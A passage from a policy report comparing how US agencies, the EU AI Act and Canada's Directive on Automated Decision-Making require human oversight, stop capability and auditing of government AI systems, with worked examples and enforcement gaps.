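|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Yes | Order the fraud unit to switch it off |
| Chief AI officer | Indirectly | Reclassify it as high-impact, so that the agency must meet the minimum practices or stop |
| Official who authorizes computer systems | Yes, on security grounds | Refuse or withdraw permission to run it |
| OMB | Indirectly | Demand the agency's reasoning; restrict its technology money |
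| Inspector general | No | Demand records, inspect, recommend |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | No | Audit for Congress, recommend |
| Congressional committee | No | Hold hearings and subpoena documents; only Congress as a whole can ban the tool by law |
| Court | Yes | Block it if a person it harms sues and proves that its use is unlawful |

The chief AI officer is probably the best person to ask, but may have approved the original classification. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 lets OMB's director use the budget to hold agency heads accountable for information technology, but this is a slow way to deal with one tool.

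Inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department head. The law bars them from running programs, so they can't switch off a system themselves. GAO belongs to Congress and can't force agencies to follow its advice. After an earlier review of agencies' AI duties, GAO reported that one agency disagreed with its recommendation and that OMB accepted one recommendation but disputed another. GAO stood by all of its recommendations.

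### What the public inventories show

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects.

Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. OMB's list presumed another 110 to be high-impact, but agencies decided they were not, ruling out about one use for every four they accepted. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent rebuild of the data, warns that a text search for "high-impact" wrongly includes these 110 in the count.

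Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be easier to apply but would cover many minor tools.

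The government's combined inventory was last updated on 14 April 2026, eleven days after the deadline for the minimum practices. That month, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance and compared their answers with their inventories.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each |
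| State | 2 | Met some practices; gave no information on appeals |
| NASA | 1 | Still developing monitoring; independent review unfinished |
| Labor | 1 | Said it had put every practice in place |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Hadn't met all the requirements |
| General Services Administration | Not stated | Inventory didn't classify uses by risk |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No update | Posted no updated inventory and didn't answer |

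No one seems to have published a count of how many high-impact uses meet the human oversight practice. VA's completed fields come closest, but they show only that the department wrote something in each one. NASA's spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed two of those guardrails as incomplete.

The missing updates matter most at Justice and Homeland Security, which reported the most high-impact uses after VA. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days by the time of the survey, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

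There is even less data on waivers. FedScoop described the Energy Department, which has a waiver at Los Alamos, as one of the only agencies using them, but gave no total. Some agencies also omit the identification numbers that let outsiders track an AI use from year to year, so a renamed tool can look like one tool retired and another started.

### What auditors found in civilian agencies

Auditors can check an agency's self-reported inventory against its records. The Small Business Administration (SBA) shows why that matters. In 2022, Congress required agencies to publish inventories every year, but the SBA published its first only in March 2026, as ExecutiveGov (2026) reports from a GAO review. The SBA could have published a list earlier. According to FedScoop, it had used a machine-learning tool to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, and it gave GAO an internal list from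 2024 with 21 uses.

The most serious findings on the minimum practices come from the Department of Agriculture (USDA). On 12 May 2026, its inspector general concluded in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* that the department hadn't fully put security and governance controls in place for its AI. ExecutiveGov reports that 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorization to operate, which is a senior official's written decision to accept a system's security risks. Those 73 uses therefore lacked approval from one of the few officials who could have refused to let them run.

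USDA also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices and an earlier one for a generative AI policy, and it had no formal process for tracking its inventory, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The inspector general wrote that the department had prioritized implementation over guardrails. USDA OIG's recommendations include new controls to ensure that staff assess whether AI uses are high-impact. Until staff do this, the department can't know which of its uses M-25-21 requires it to stop.

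VA's inspector general looked at generative AI chat tools in hospitals and clinics. A preliminary memo warned of a "potential patient safety risk" because the health service had no formal way to "identify, track, or resolve" the technology's risks, according to FedAgent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* links the problem to the department's effort to remove barriers to innovation, in line with OMB's 2025 memo.

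VA's inventory looks much better than that. Both accounts may be accurate, since a general chat tool doesn't have to be on the high-impact list even if a nurse uses it to summarize a patient's record. So VA's 90 completed entries don't show how well it controls the rest of its AI.

Other audits found gaps in how agencies manage AI as a whole. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in December 2025 that the department had no department-wide framework for governing AI, according to MeriTalk. At the Internal Revenue Service, GAO found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency and that there was no process for checking whether they served the agency's goals. These findings concern management rather than a particular faulty system, but an agency that can't say who is responsible for its AI will struggle to correct it quickly.

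GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI contracts and use them in later ones. It made four recommendations, to the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the General Services Administration and VA, and all four agencies agreed. This could help with controllability, because an office that had trouble getting test access from a vendor could advise the next buyer to require it in the contract.

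### The Pentagon's testing office

For weapons, the main internal check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office approves operational test plans for major programs, and by law the largest programs can't enter full production until its director has reported on the results. But the director can't veto a weapon, so the Pentagon may go ahead even after a damning report.

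In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that the law didn't require or that duplicated other work. The office cost about $377 million a year, and he promised in his memo to save more than $300 million of it, according to CBS News. The order cut the office's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support.

GAO examined the effects between January and June 2026, using staffing data, documents and interviews with officials. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff who assess individual programs told the auditors they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well. They also said the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Employees of a shrinking office have an interest in saying so, but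 GAO itself concluded that capacity had fallen. The Pentagon responded with technical comments.

The office has since regained some positions. GAO's breakdown by unit, which accounts for 89 of the original positions, shows 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office therefore still has only about half as many positions as before, or fewer if the starting point is 126. Its oversight list shrank less, by about a third, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

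The gap is wider for fast-track programs, which skip some of the usual purchasing steps to get weapons to troops sooner. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's staff warned that the military services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests.

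If the Army bought the drone with the map box this way, the weapons directive would still require realistic tests and the senior reviews. But if the drone wasn't on the testing office's list, the Army would largely be checking its own work, and the senior reviewers would have no independent assessment of whether the drone stopped at the edge of the box.

### What Congress did about the cuts

Congress has resisted the cuts but hasn't reversed them. For fiscal 2026, it provided $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the Pentagon requested, according to ArcaMax. Lawmakers also criticized the staff reductions in a statement that isn't legally binding. The extra money helps with contracts and test equipment, but it doesn't restore the positions the secretary abolished.

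The defense policy act for the same year requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The Arms Control Association reported that the administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. At the same time, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to give the office a central role in testing autonomous weapons. The secretary could argue that a smaller office can still do what the law requires, since the act doesn't set a minimum amount.

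In early December 2026, it was still unconfirmed whether Congress would accept the two-thirds cut. The defense policy bill released on 8 December authorizes spending but doesn't provide the money, which comes from a separate appropriations act. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Hegseth's reorganization had eliminated the senior deputy positions, and the reports had stopped being publicly available over the summer.

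### What outsiders can't see

All the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by 31 July 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, sent Hegseth 26 questions about the cuts and the missing reports, and asked for answers by 26 August. In their letter, they point out that if a report is classified or otherwise restricted, the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version too (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

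A defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the weapons testing reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible because AI makes it easier to combine small details from hundreds of pages. It is less convincing for reports that had been public for years, which adversaries could already have copied. On 17 August, the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website, though without links to them, and published its own copies. By the end of the month, Defense News reported, readers needed a Pentagon identity card to see the collection.

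Even complete test reports would reveal little about the senior review of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon, or whether the Army has called one semi-autonomous to avoid the review.

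OMB's combined inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Some secrecy is necessary, because an enemy that knew when a drone aborts its mission could trigger the abort. But publishing the number of systems reviewed, rejected or waived each year would reveal much less. In national security, the remaining checks depend mostly on executive branch officials and on committee members with access to classified information, who may not be able to tell the public what they learn.

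### Consequences on paper and in practice

The last column of the table lists the cases on public record by early December 2026. Other cases may exist, especially in classified programs.

| Requirement | Whom it binds | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11: AI designed to be controllable | National security agencies | Agency heads; White House | None stated for agencies | None found |
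| NSPM-11: end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies | Agency heads, and vendors indirectly | Agency heads; the president's advisers receive waiver reports | Vendor loses its contracts | None found; Anthropic's exclusion rests on another law |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review of autonomous weapons | Military services | Senior Pentagon officials | No approval to develop or field the weapon | None public |
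| M-25-21: minimum practices for high-impact AI | Civilian agencies | Chief AI officers; OMB; inspectors general | Agency must stop using the AI | VA retired or pulled back four uses; Labor said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| Advancing American AI Act: yearly public inventory | Most civilian agencies | OMB; GAO | No set penalty | GAO criticized the SBA |
| Authorization to operate | Agencies | Security officials; inspectors general | System shouldn't run | No shutdown found at USDA, despite 73 unauthorized uses |
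| GSA's AI clause | Vendors of large language models | Contracting officers | Suspension, or termination with a share of the costs | None found; in effect since October 2026 |

M-25-21 is the only requirement in the table with recorded cases of agencies stopping their use of AI systems, and the agencies made those decisions themselves. Unlike NSPM-11's duty to adopt controllable AI, it has a fixed deadline and a definite consequence. This is some evidence that a specific rule can change what agencies do without a court or an outside regulator. But USDA missed the deadline, and the public response so far has been an inspector general's report with recommendations. OMB could use its budget power in such a case, but there is no public sign that it has done so over AI.

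## What does EU law require of public authorities?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for human oversight of AI. It binds the companies that supply AI and the public authorities that use it, and regulators outside those authorities can enforce it. However, its main oversight rules don't apply until 2 December 2027, and an authority with an older system may have until August 2030 to comply.

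The Act requires human oversight and lists five things that the person overseeing a system must be able to do. Together these cover monitoring and correction, the two parts of NSPM-11's definition of controllability, though the Act has no general requirement by that name.

### Which public-sector systems are high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a system can qualify because of the product it belongs to or the purpose it serves. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives lifts, toys and vehicles as examples of products. The purposes matter more for most government offices. Annex III of the Act lists them, including deciding who gets public benefits, hiring staff, policing, border control and assisting courts.

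A vendor can claim an exception for a system that has a listed purpose but poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. The vendor must record its reasons before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. It must also register the system in an EU database, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm. An Annex III system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for the exception.

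Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In contrast, a US agency can treat a hiring tool as not high-impact if officials independently review the evidence behind its output. The EU guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but its adoption was still unconfirmed in early December.

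### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. If a European army bought the tank-hunting drone or the translation model from the earlier examples, the Act wouldn't require anyone to be able to stop it. That requirement would have to come from national law, the law of war or the army's own orders.

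The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if the army lent its translation model to detectives investigating burglaries, the Act would apply to the detectives' use. Police and border agencies aren't exempt merely because their work concerns security, although some of the Act's rules are looser for them. The Act and NSPM-11 therefore mostly cover different parts of government, and the Act contains little for a European defense ministry that is comparable to the Pentagon's weapons directive.

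### The five abilities of an overseer

The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts it on the market the "provider", and the organization that uses it the "deployer". *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires the provider to design the system for oversight. The table applies the five abilities to a benefits agency in an EU country. The agency buys a system that ranks new disability claims by how likely each claimant is to qualify. The agency pays the claims at the top quickly and investigates those at the bottom before paying.

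| What the overseer must be able to do | What the ranking system might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A list of the claims it ranks badly, and alerts when the ranking shifts |
| Remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output | Examples of wrong rankings, shown during training and in use |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a rank means and which facts lowered it |
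| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to pay a low-ranked claim without the system's agreement |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | A "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" |

Overriding the system corrects one claim, while stopping it prevents further errors in all of them. The words "safe state" matter because a sudden stop can also do harm, and NSPM-11's definition has no equivalent. If halting the ranking also halted payments, claimants would go without money. In a safe state for this system, caseworkers would probably take claims in order of arrival.

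The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five. The vendor must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and could argue that a page in the manual is enough. Article 14 doesn't require evidence that caseworkers who know about the bias catch the system's mistakes.

All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The vendor must build oversight measures into the system only when this is technically feasible, and it can leave other measures to the agency. For example, it might instruct the agency to have a second caseworker check every low-ranked claim, which the agency may not have budgeted for.

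The Act's preamble goes further on systems that act by themselves. Recital 73, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. Such a constraint could stop an AI agent from raising its own spending limit. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles, so a regulator couldn't fine a vendor for breaching Recital 73 alone.

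### Two people for a face match

Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification, which is the use of software to identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces from a station camera with a database. A public authority may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A second officer who signs whatever the first has approved wouldn't meet this requirement.

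The check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use the technology in these fields, so a country could remove the check for most of its public users. The argument for the exception is that border guards may have only seconds to act on a match, but this argument is weaker for a detective searching last month's footage.

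When police use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect, Article 26 also requires a court or an administrative authority to authorize the use in advance or within 48 hours. If the request fails, the police must stop using the system at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They don't need authorization for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts.

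### What the vendor must do, and what the agency must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* contains most of deployers' duties, and two other articles add duties for public bodies. For the ranking system, the work divides as follows.

| Stage | Vendor | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Design for oversight; write instructions; register itself and the system | Assign overseers; assess effects on rights; register its use |
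| In use | Keep monitoring how the system performs | Follow the instructions; monitor; keep logs; tell claimants that AI is involved |
| When a fault appears | Correct, disable or withdraw the system | Suspend use; tell the vendor and the regulator |

The agency's overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The caseworker in the earlier example, whose manager marks her down for overrides, arguably lacks both authority and support, so her agency would be in breach. Agencies remain free to organize their own staff, and the Act does not specify how many overseers they need or limit how many claims one person can supervise.

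Before first using the system, the agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment covers how and how often the agency will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the agency will do if the harm occurs. The agency must update the assessment when the facts change. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Under M-25-21, a US agency instead needs an independent internal reviewer but doesn't routinely send the assessment to a regulator.

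An authority can't avoid the assessment by hiring a company to run the service. Article 27 also covers private companies that carry out public tasks, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* lists healthcare, housing and social services among the fields where they do so.

The agency must then register its use of the system. It may not use a system that the vendor hasn't registered. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, most entries are public, but those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Countries keep their own registers of systems used in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity.

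In the fourth month, an overseer notices that people in sheltered housing keep falling to the bottom of the ranking. The agency now has reason to think that the system may put fundamental rights at risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must inform the vendor and the regulator and suspend the system "without undue delay". M-25-21 lets a US agency keep using a system while it tries to reduce the risk, and requires it to stop only if it can't reduce the risk. EU law requires the agency to suspend the system earlier, without having to prove that it discriminates.

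Like M-25-21, the Act doesn't expressly require the agency to reopen past refusals. Claimants who appeal under national law may need the system's logs as evidence. Agencies must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If an appeal can take a year, an agency that deletes its logs after six months may destroy the records that would show what went wrong.

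If the agency instead adapts a general chatbot to rank claims, it gives the product a high-risk purpose and so becomes the provider, with the duty to design for oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the rules for this situation in July 2026. The original vendor must now tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. A vendor is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, so an agency should check the terms for this restriction before it starts building.

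### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus moved both dates less than a month before the first.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on certain uses, and a duty to support staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the purposes in Annex III, including public benefits |
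| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The same rules for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Rules for older AI components of large EU databases, such as those for borders and visas |

The AI Act takes full effect for new systems in 2028, the year given in the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) continues to the end of 2030 because of the transition periods.

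These transition periods can also cover copies sold after the rules take effect. According to the Omnibus recitals, what counts is the date the vendor first put that type and model on the market. If the vendor sells one copy of the ranking system to a city in November 2027, it can sell identical copies to other agencies in 2029, and neither it nor those agencies would have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030. A significant change to the design ends this protection. The rule spares authorities from replacing working systems, but it also gives vendors a reason to launch early and to postpone improvements that would count as significant changes.

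It is less clear when registration starts. The Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk AI, but the article on registration is in Section 5, so read literally, registration has applied since August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, which doesn't apply until December 2027, so authorities would have to register systems in a category that has no legal effect yet. It is more sensible to read registration as applying only once the definition does, though the Commission doesn't appear to have published an answer.

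Since February 2025 the Act has required public authorities to address their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, and authorities must now take measures to support that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule that overseers of high-risk systems must be competent takes effect with the other high-risk duties.

### The missing technical standards

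The European Union cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the Commission's request, and a vendor that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. A standard on oversight could turn Article 14's general wording into testable requirements, such as how quickly a stop must take effect.

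CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Vendors can demonstrate compliance without it, but each would then have to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and regulators in 27 countries might disagree.

The Commission must also write guidelines on Article 14. The Omnibus extends this task to the deployers' duties in Article 26 and requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others. A small town with one computer specialist would probably get more help from a worked example of competent oversight than from a standard written for engineers.

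### Who enforces the rules

A market surveillance authority can demand documents, inspect a system, and order the vendor to correct it or take it off the market. These powers go further than those of a US inspector general, who can only recommend that an agency stop. People who think a system has broken the rules can complain to the authority. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain a system's documentation. Under the Omnibus, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the vendor or the agency if it doesn't have it.

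Supervision can be split between two regulators. If one company makes both the ranking system and the general-purpose model underneath, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises that company, while the national authority still supervises the benefits agency. Either regulator can ask the other for help, and the AI Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. That may be too long for claimants waiting for payments, but the agency's duty to suspend use of the system doesn't depend on the AI Office's answer.

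A large company that breaches Article 14 or Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Act doesn't list the rights assessment in Article 27 among the breaches subject to these fines, so the penalty for skipping it depends mostly on national law.

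Article 99(8) also lets each country decide how far regulators may fine its public bodies. Two benefits agencies in different countries could ignore the same warning from an overseer, and one might pay a large fine while the other paid nothing. A reasonable argument against such fines is that they move money from one public budget to another and may reduce what the agency can spend on claimants. The Omnibus expressly allows countries to use warnings and other non-monetary measures. For a public body, an order to stop using the system may be a stronger incentive than a fine.

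The EU's own institutions have a separate regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. If the European Parliament used AI to choose among job applicants, the regulator would check whether the Parliament had assigned competent people to oversee the system.

Enforcement of the high-risk rules is untested because the duties haven't taken effect yet. Some countries were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

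### Model clauses for buying AI

An authority that wants these safeguards before the Act requires them can write them into its contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provide a template. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk and a commentary on how to adapt the text.

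The clause on oversight repeats Article 14's five abilities almost word for word, but as the vendor's promise to the buyer. It also drops the condition that built-in measures must be technically feasible. An optional annex lets the buyer list the exact measures the vendor must have in place before delivery. The benefits agency could use this annex to add two requirements that are not in Article 14: that the system hide each claim's rank until a caseworker has recorded her own view, and that a stop take effect within one minute.

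Other clauses support oversight:

- The vendor must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's own environment.
- An optional term gives the buyer access to logs in real time.
- If the vendor has reason to think the system breaches the clauses, it must correct it immediately and tell the buyer.
- Another optional set of terms requires the vendor to help explain individual decisions, and can extend to the source code.

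The buyer may audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a vendor that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer can publish the conclusions. It normally pays the auditor and compensates the vendor for its costs, but owes the vendor nothing if the audit reveals a breach. The clauses don't let the buyer suspend the system at any time, as GSA's clause lets US agencies do, so a careful buyer would add that right to the main contract.

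The clauses can also cover software that doesn't count as AI under the Act, such as the staff-written checklist in the earlier fraud example.

The EU's model contractual clauses bind a vendor only if it agrees to them. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes them as non-binding, and the Commission calls its text a working document that doesn't represent its official position. No EU rule requires an authority to use the clauses, and a vendor with a popular product can refuse them. Once both sides sign, however, the vendor owes the buyer the duties in the clauses under contract law, including for systems that the AI Act won't apply to until 2030.

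## What do Canada, Britain, Australia, China and New York require?

Canada's federal government sorts its automated decisions into four levels of impact and requires a human to make the final decision in the top two. Britain gives people a right to human intervention after a computer makes a decision about them, and Australia makes named officials accountable for each risky use of AI. Chinese rules often use the word "controllable", but mostly about suppliers and data. New York State passed a strict law on automated decisions in 2024 and cut it back within months. Most of these rules bind only the government that wrote them, and only some of the British and Chinese ones carry fines.

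### Canada's directive and what it covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of Canadian cabinet ministers, issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and departments have had to comply with it since April 2020. The directive isn't a statute, and it applies to vendors only through contracts. The government last amended it on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

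The directive covers any system that makes or helps make an administrative decision about a client, meaning a decision that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system counts even if an officer makes the final decision, and even if it contains no AI. The staff-written fraud checklist from the earlier American example, which M-25-21 doesn't cover, would probably fall under the Canadian rules because it replaces a caseworker's judgment. A program that only applies an age limit copied from a regulation would not be covered.

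The guide also lists tools that screen résumés and tools that summarize a client's file for an officer who decides eligibility. The US personnel office treats similar hiring tools more leniently. The directive covers pilots once their output affects real clients, whereas M-25-21 exempts certified pilots from the minimum practices.

The directive's gaps are mostly in which institutions it covers. It applies to about 97 federal bodies but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes many decisions about individuals. It covers the Department of National Defence but not the armed forces. It also doesn't cover national security systems, though the government asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. A department that can't meet a requirement may ask a government-wide technology board for an exception.

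### Four levels of impact

A department finds a system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.

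The table combines the current score bands and peer review rules with the rules on decisions and approval from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Risk score | Who may make the final decision | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system | None | No special approval |
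| II: moderate | 26–50% | The system | At least one | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | A human | At least one | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A human | At least two | The Treasury Board |

At levels III and IV, people must also intervene at specified points before the final decision. An officer who first sees a case when a finished refusal arrives for signature wouldn't satisfy this requirement. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, still describes the rule on human decisions as mandatory, although it cites the 2023 text.

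The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed going further, by requiring that people be able to override the system's decisions at every level. Departments would have had to record each override, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to take corrective action. This proposal is close to what NSPM-11 means by controllability, and a log of overrides is also an easy way to learn whether officers ever disagree with the system. It is unconfirmed how much of this wording was kept in the June 2025 amendments.

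### A work permit tool in the assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses automation to process applications for work permit extensions and for post-graduation work permits (PGWPs), which let foreign graduates stay and work. According to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, the tools identify routine cases and can approve an applicant's eligibility using criteria that officers developed. An officer then checks whether the applicant is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If the tools don't approve an applicant's eligibility, an officer can do so after reviewing the file.

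The assessment by IRCC (2023) gave the system 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points. On the current scale, the calculation would run as follows:

1. The risk score is 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is level II.
2. The department would need 62 mitigation points for the deduction. It has 35, so the score stays at 52.
3. At level II, it must consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary. The system may make final decisions alone.

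IRCC's own result was also level II, but it used an older questionnaire, so a fresh assessment could give a different score. The department kept an officer in charge of the final decision, although this level didn't require it. It also said it might not disclose the tools' rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Applicants who can't see the rules depend more on the officer and on the expert who reviewed the tools.

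One odd effect of the scoring is that other safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision. If a Canadian department assesses the disability claims agent at 95 risk points, or 56%, the agent is at level III and a caseworker must make every final decision. But if the department also earns 65 mitigation points, for thorough consultation, good data checks and a clear appeals process, it deducts 15% from its score, which falls to 48%. The agent is then at level II and may refuse claims by itself. Those measures probably make the agent safer, but a consultation held before launch is no substitute for having a caseworker decide the claim.

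The total score can also understate a serious harm. The questions on the type of decision and its impact are together worth at most 60 points. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no other risk points would score 36%, which is level II. No real system would have quite those answers, but the questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people and the environment.

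Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about a vendor's model may get a lower risk score than one that has looked into it.

### Peer review, vendors and enforcement

Peer review is the main check on such scores. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the department's answers and confirms the impact level. If there are discrepancies, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with them. The review then covers data, fairness, privacy, security and the model. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months. The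 department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system is used.

The reviewer can't stop a launch. The report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program, who considers it along with the department's response. Reviewers also don't have to reproduce the system's results, so they could miss a mistake that shows up only when someone reruns the data.

Peer reviewers may come from another department. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* says that the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed a different IRCC work permit model. Such a reviewer is further from the project than the internal reviewer M-25-21 requires, but the guide warns that departments reviewing each other's work may seem biased.

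This step is not required for level I systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload lists a score of 30, which put the tool at level I under an older questionnaire. The listed requirements did not include peer review or notice to clients. The officials who filled in the questionnaire therefore also determined that no outsider had to check it.

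The directive is stricter with vendors than many American contracts are. If a department licenses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and may bring in outside auditors. The 2023 text also requires the vendor to deliver every released version to the department, so an investigator could run the version used to refuse a particular claim even if the vendor had replaced it.

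The secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance. The 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate, within what the Financial Administration Act permits. The directive sets no fixed penalty and doesn't expressly require a department to switch off a system that breaks the rules. The 2024 draft left out the section on consequences, though the government's general framework for managing compliance would presumably still have applied.

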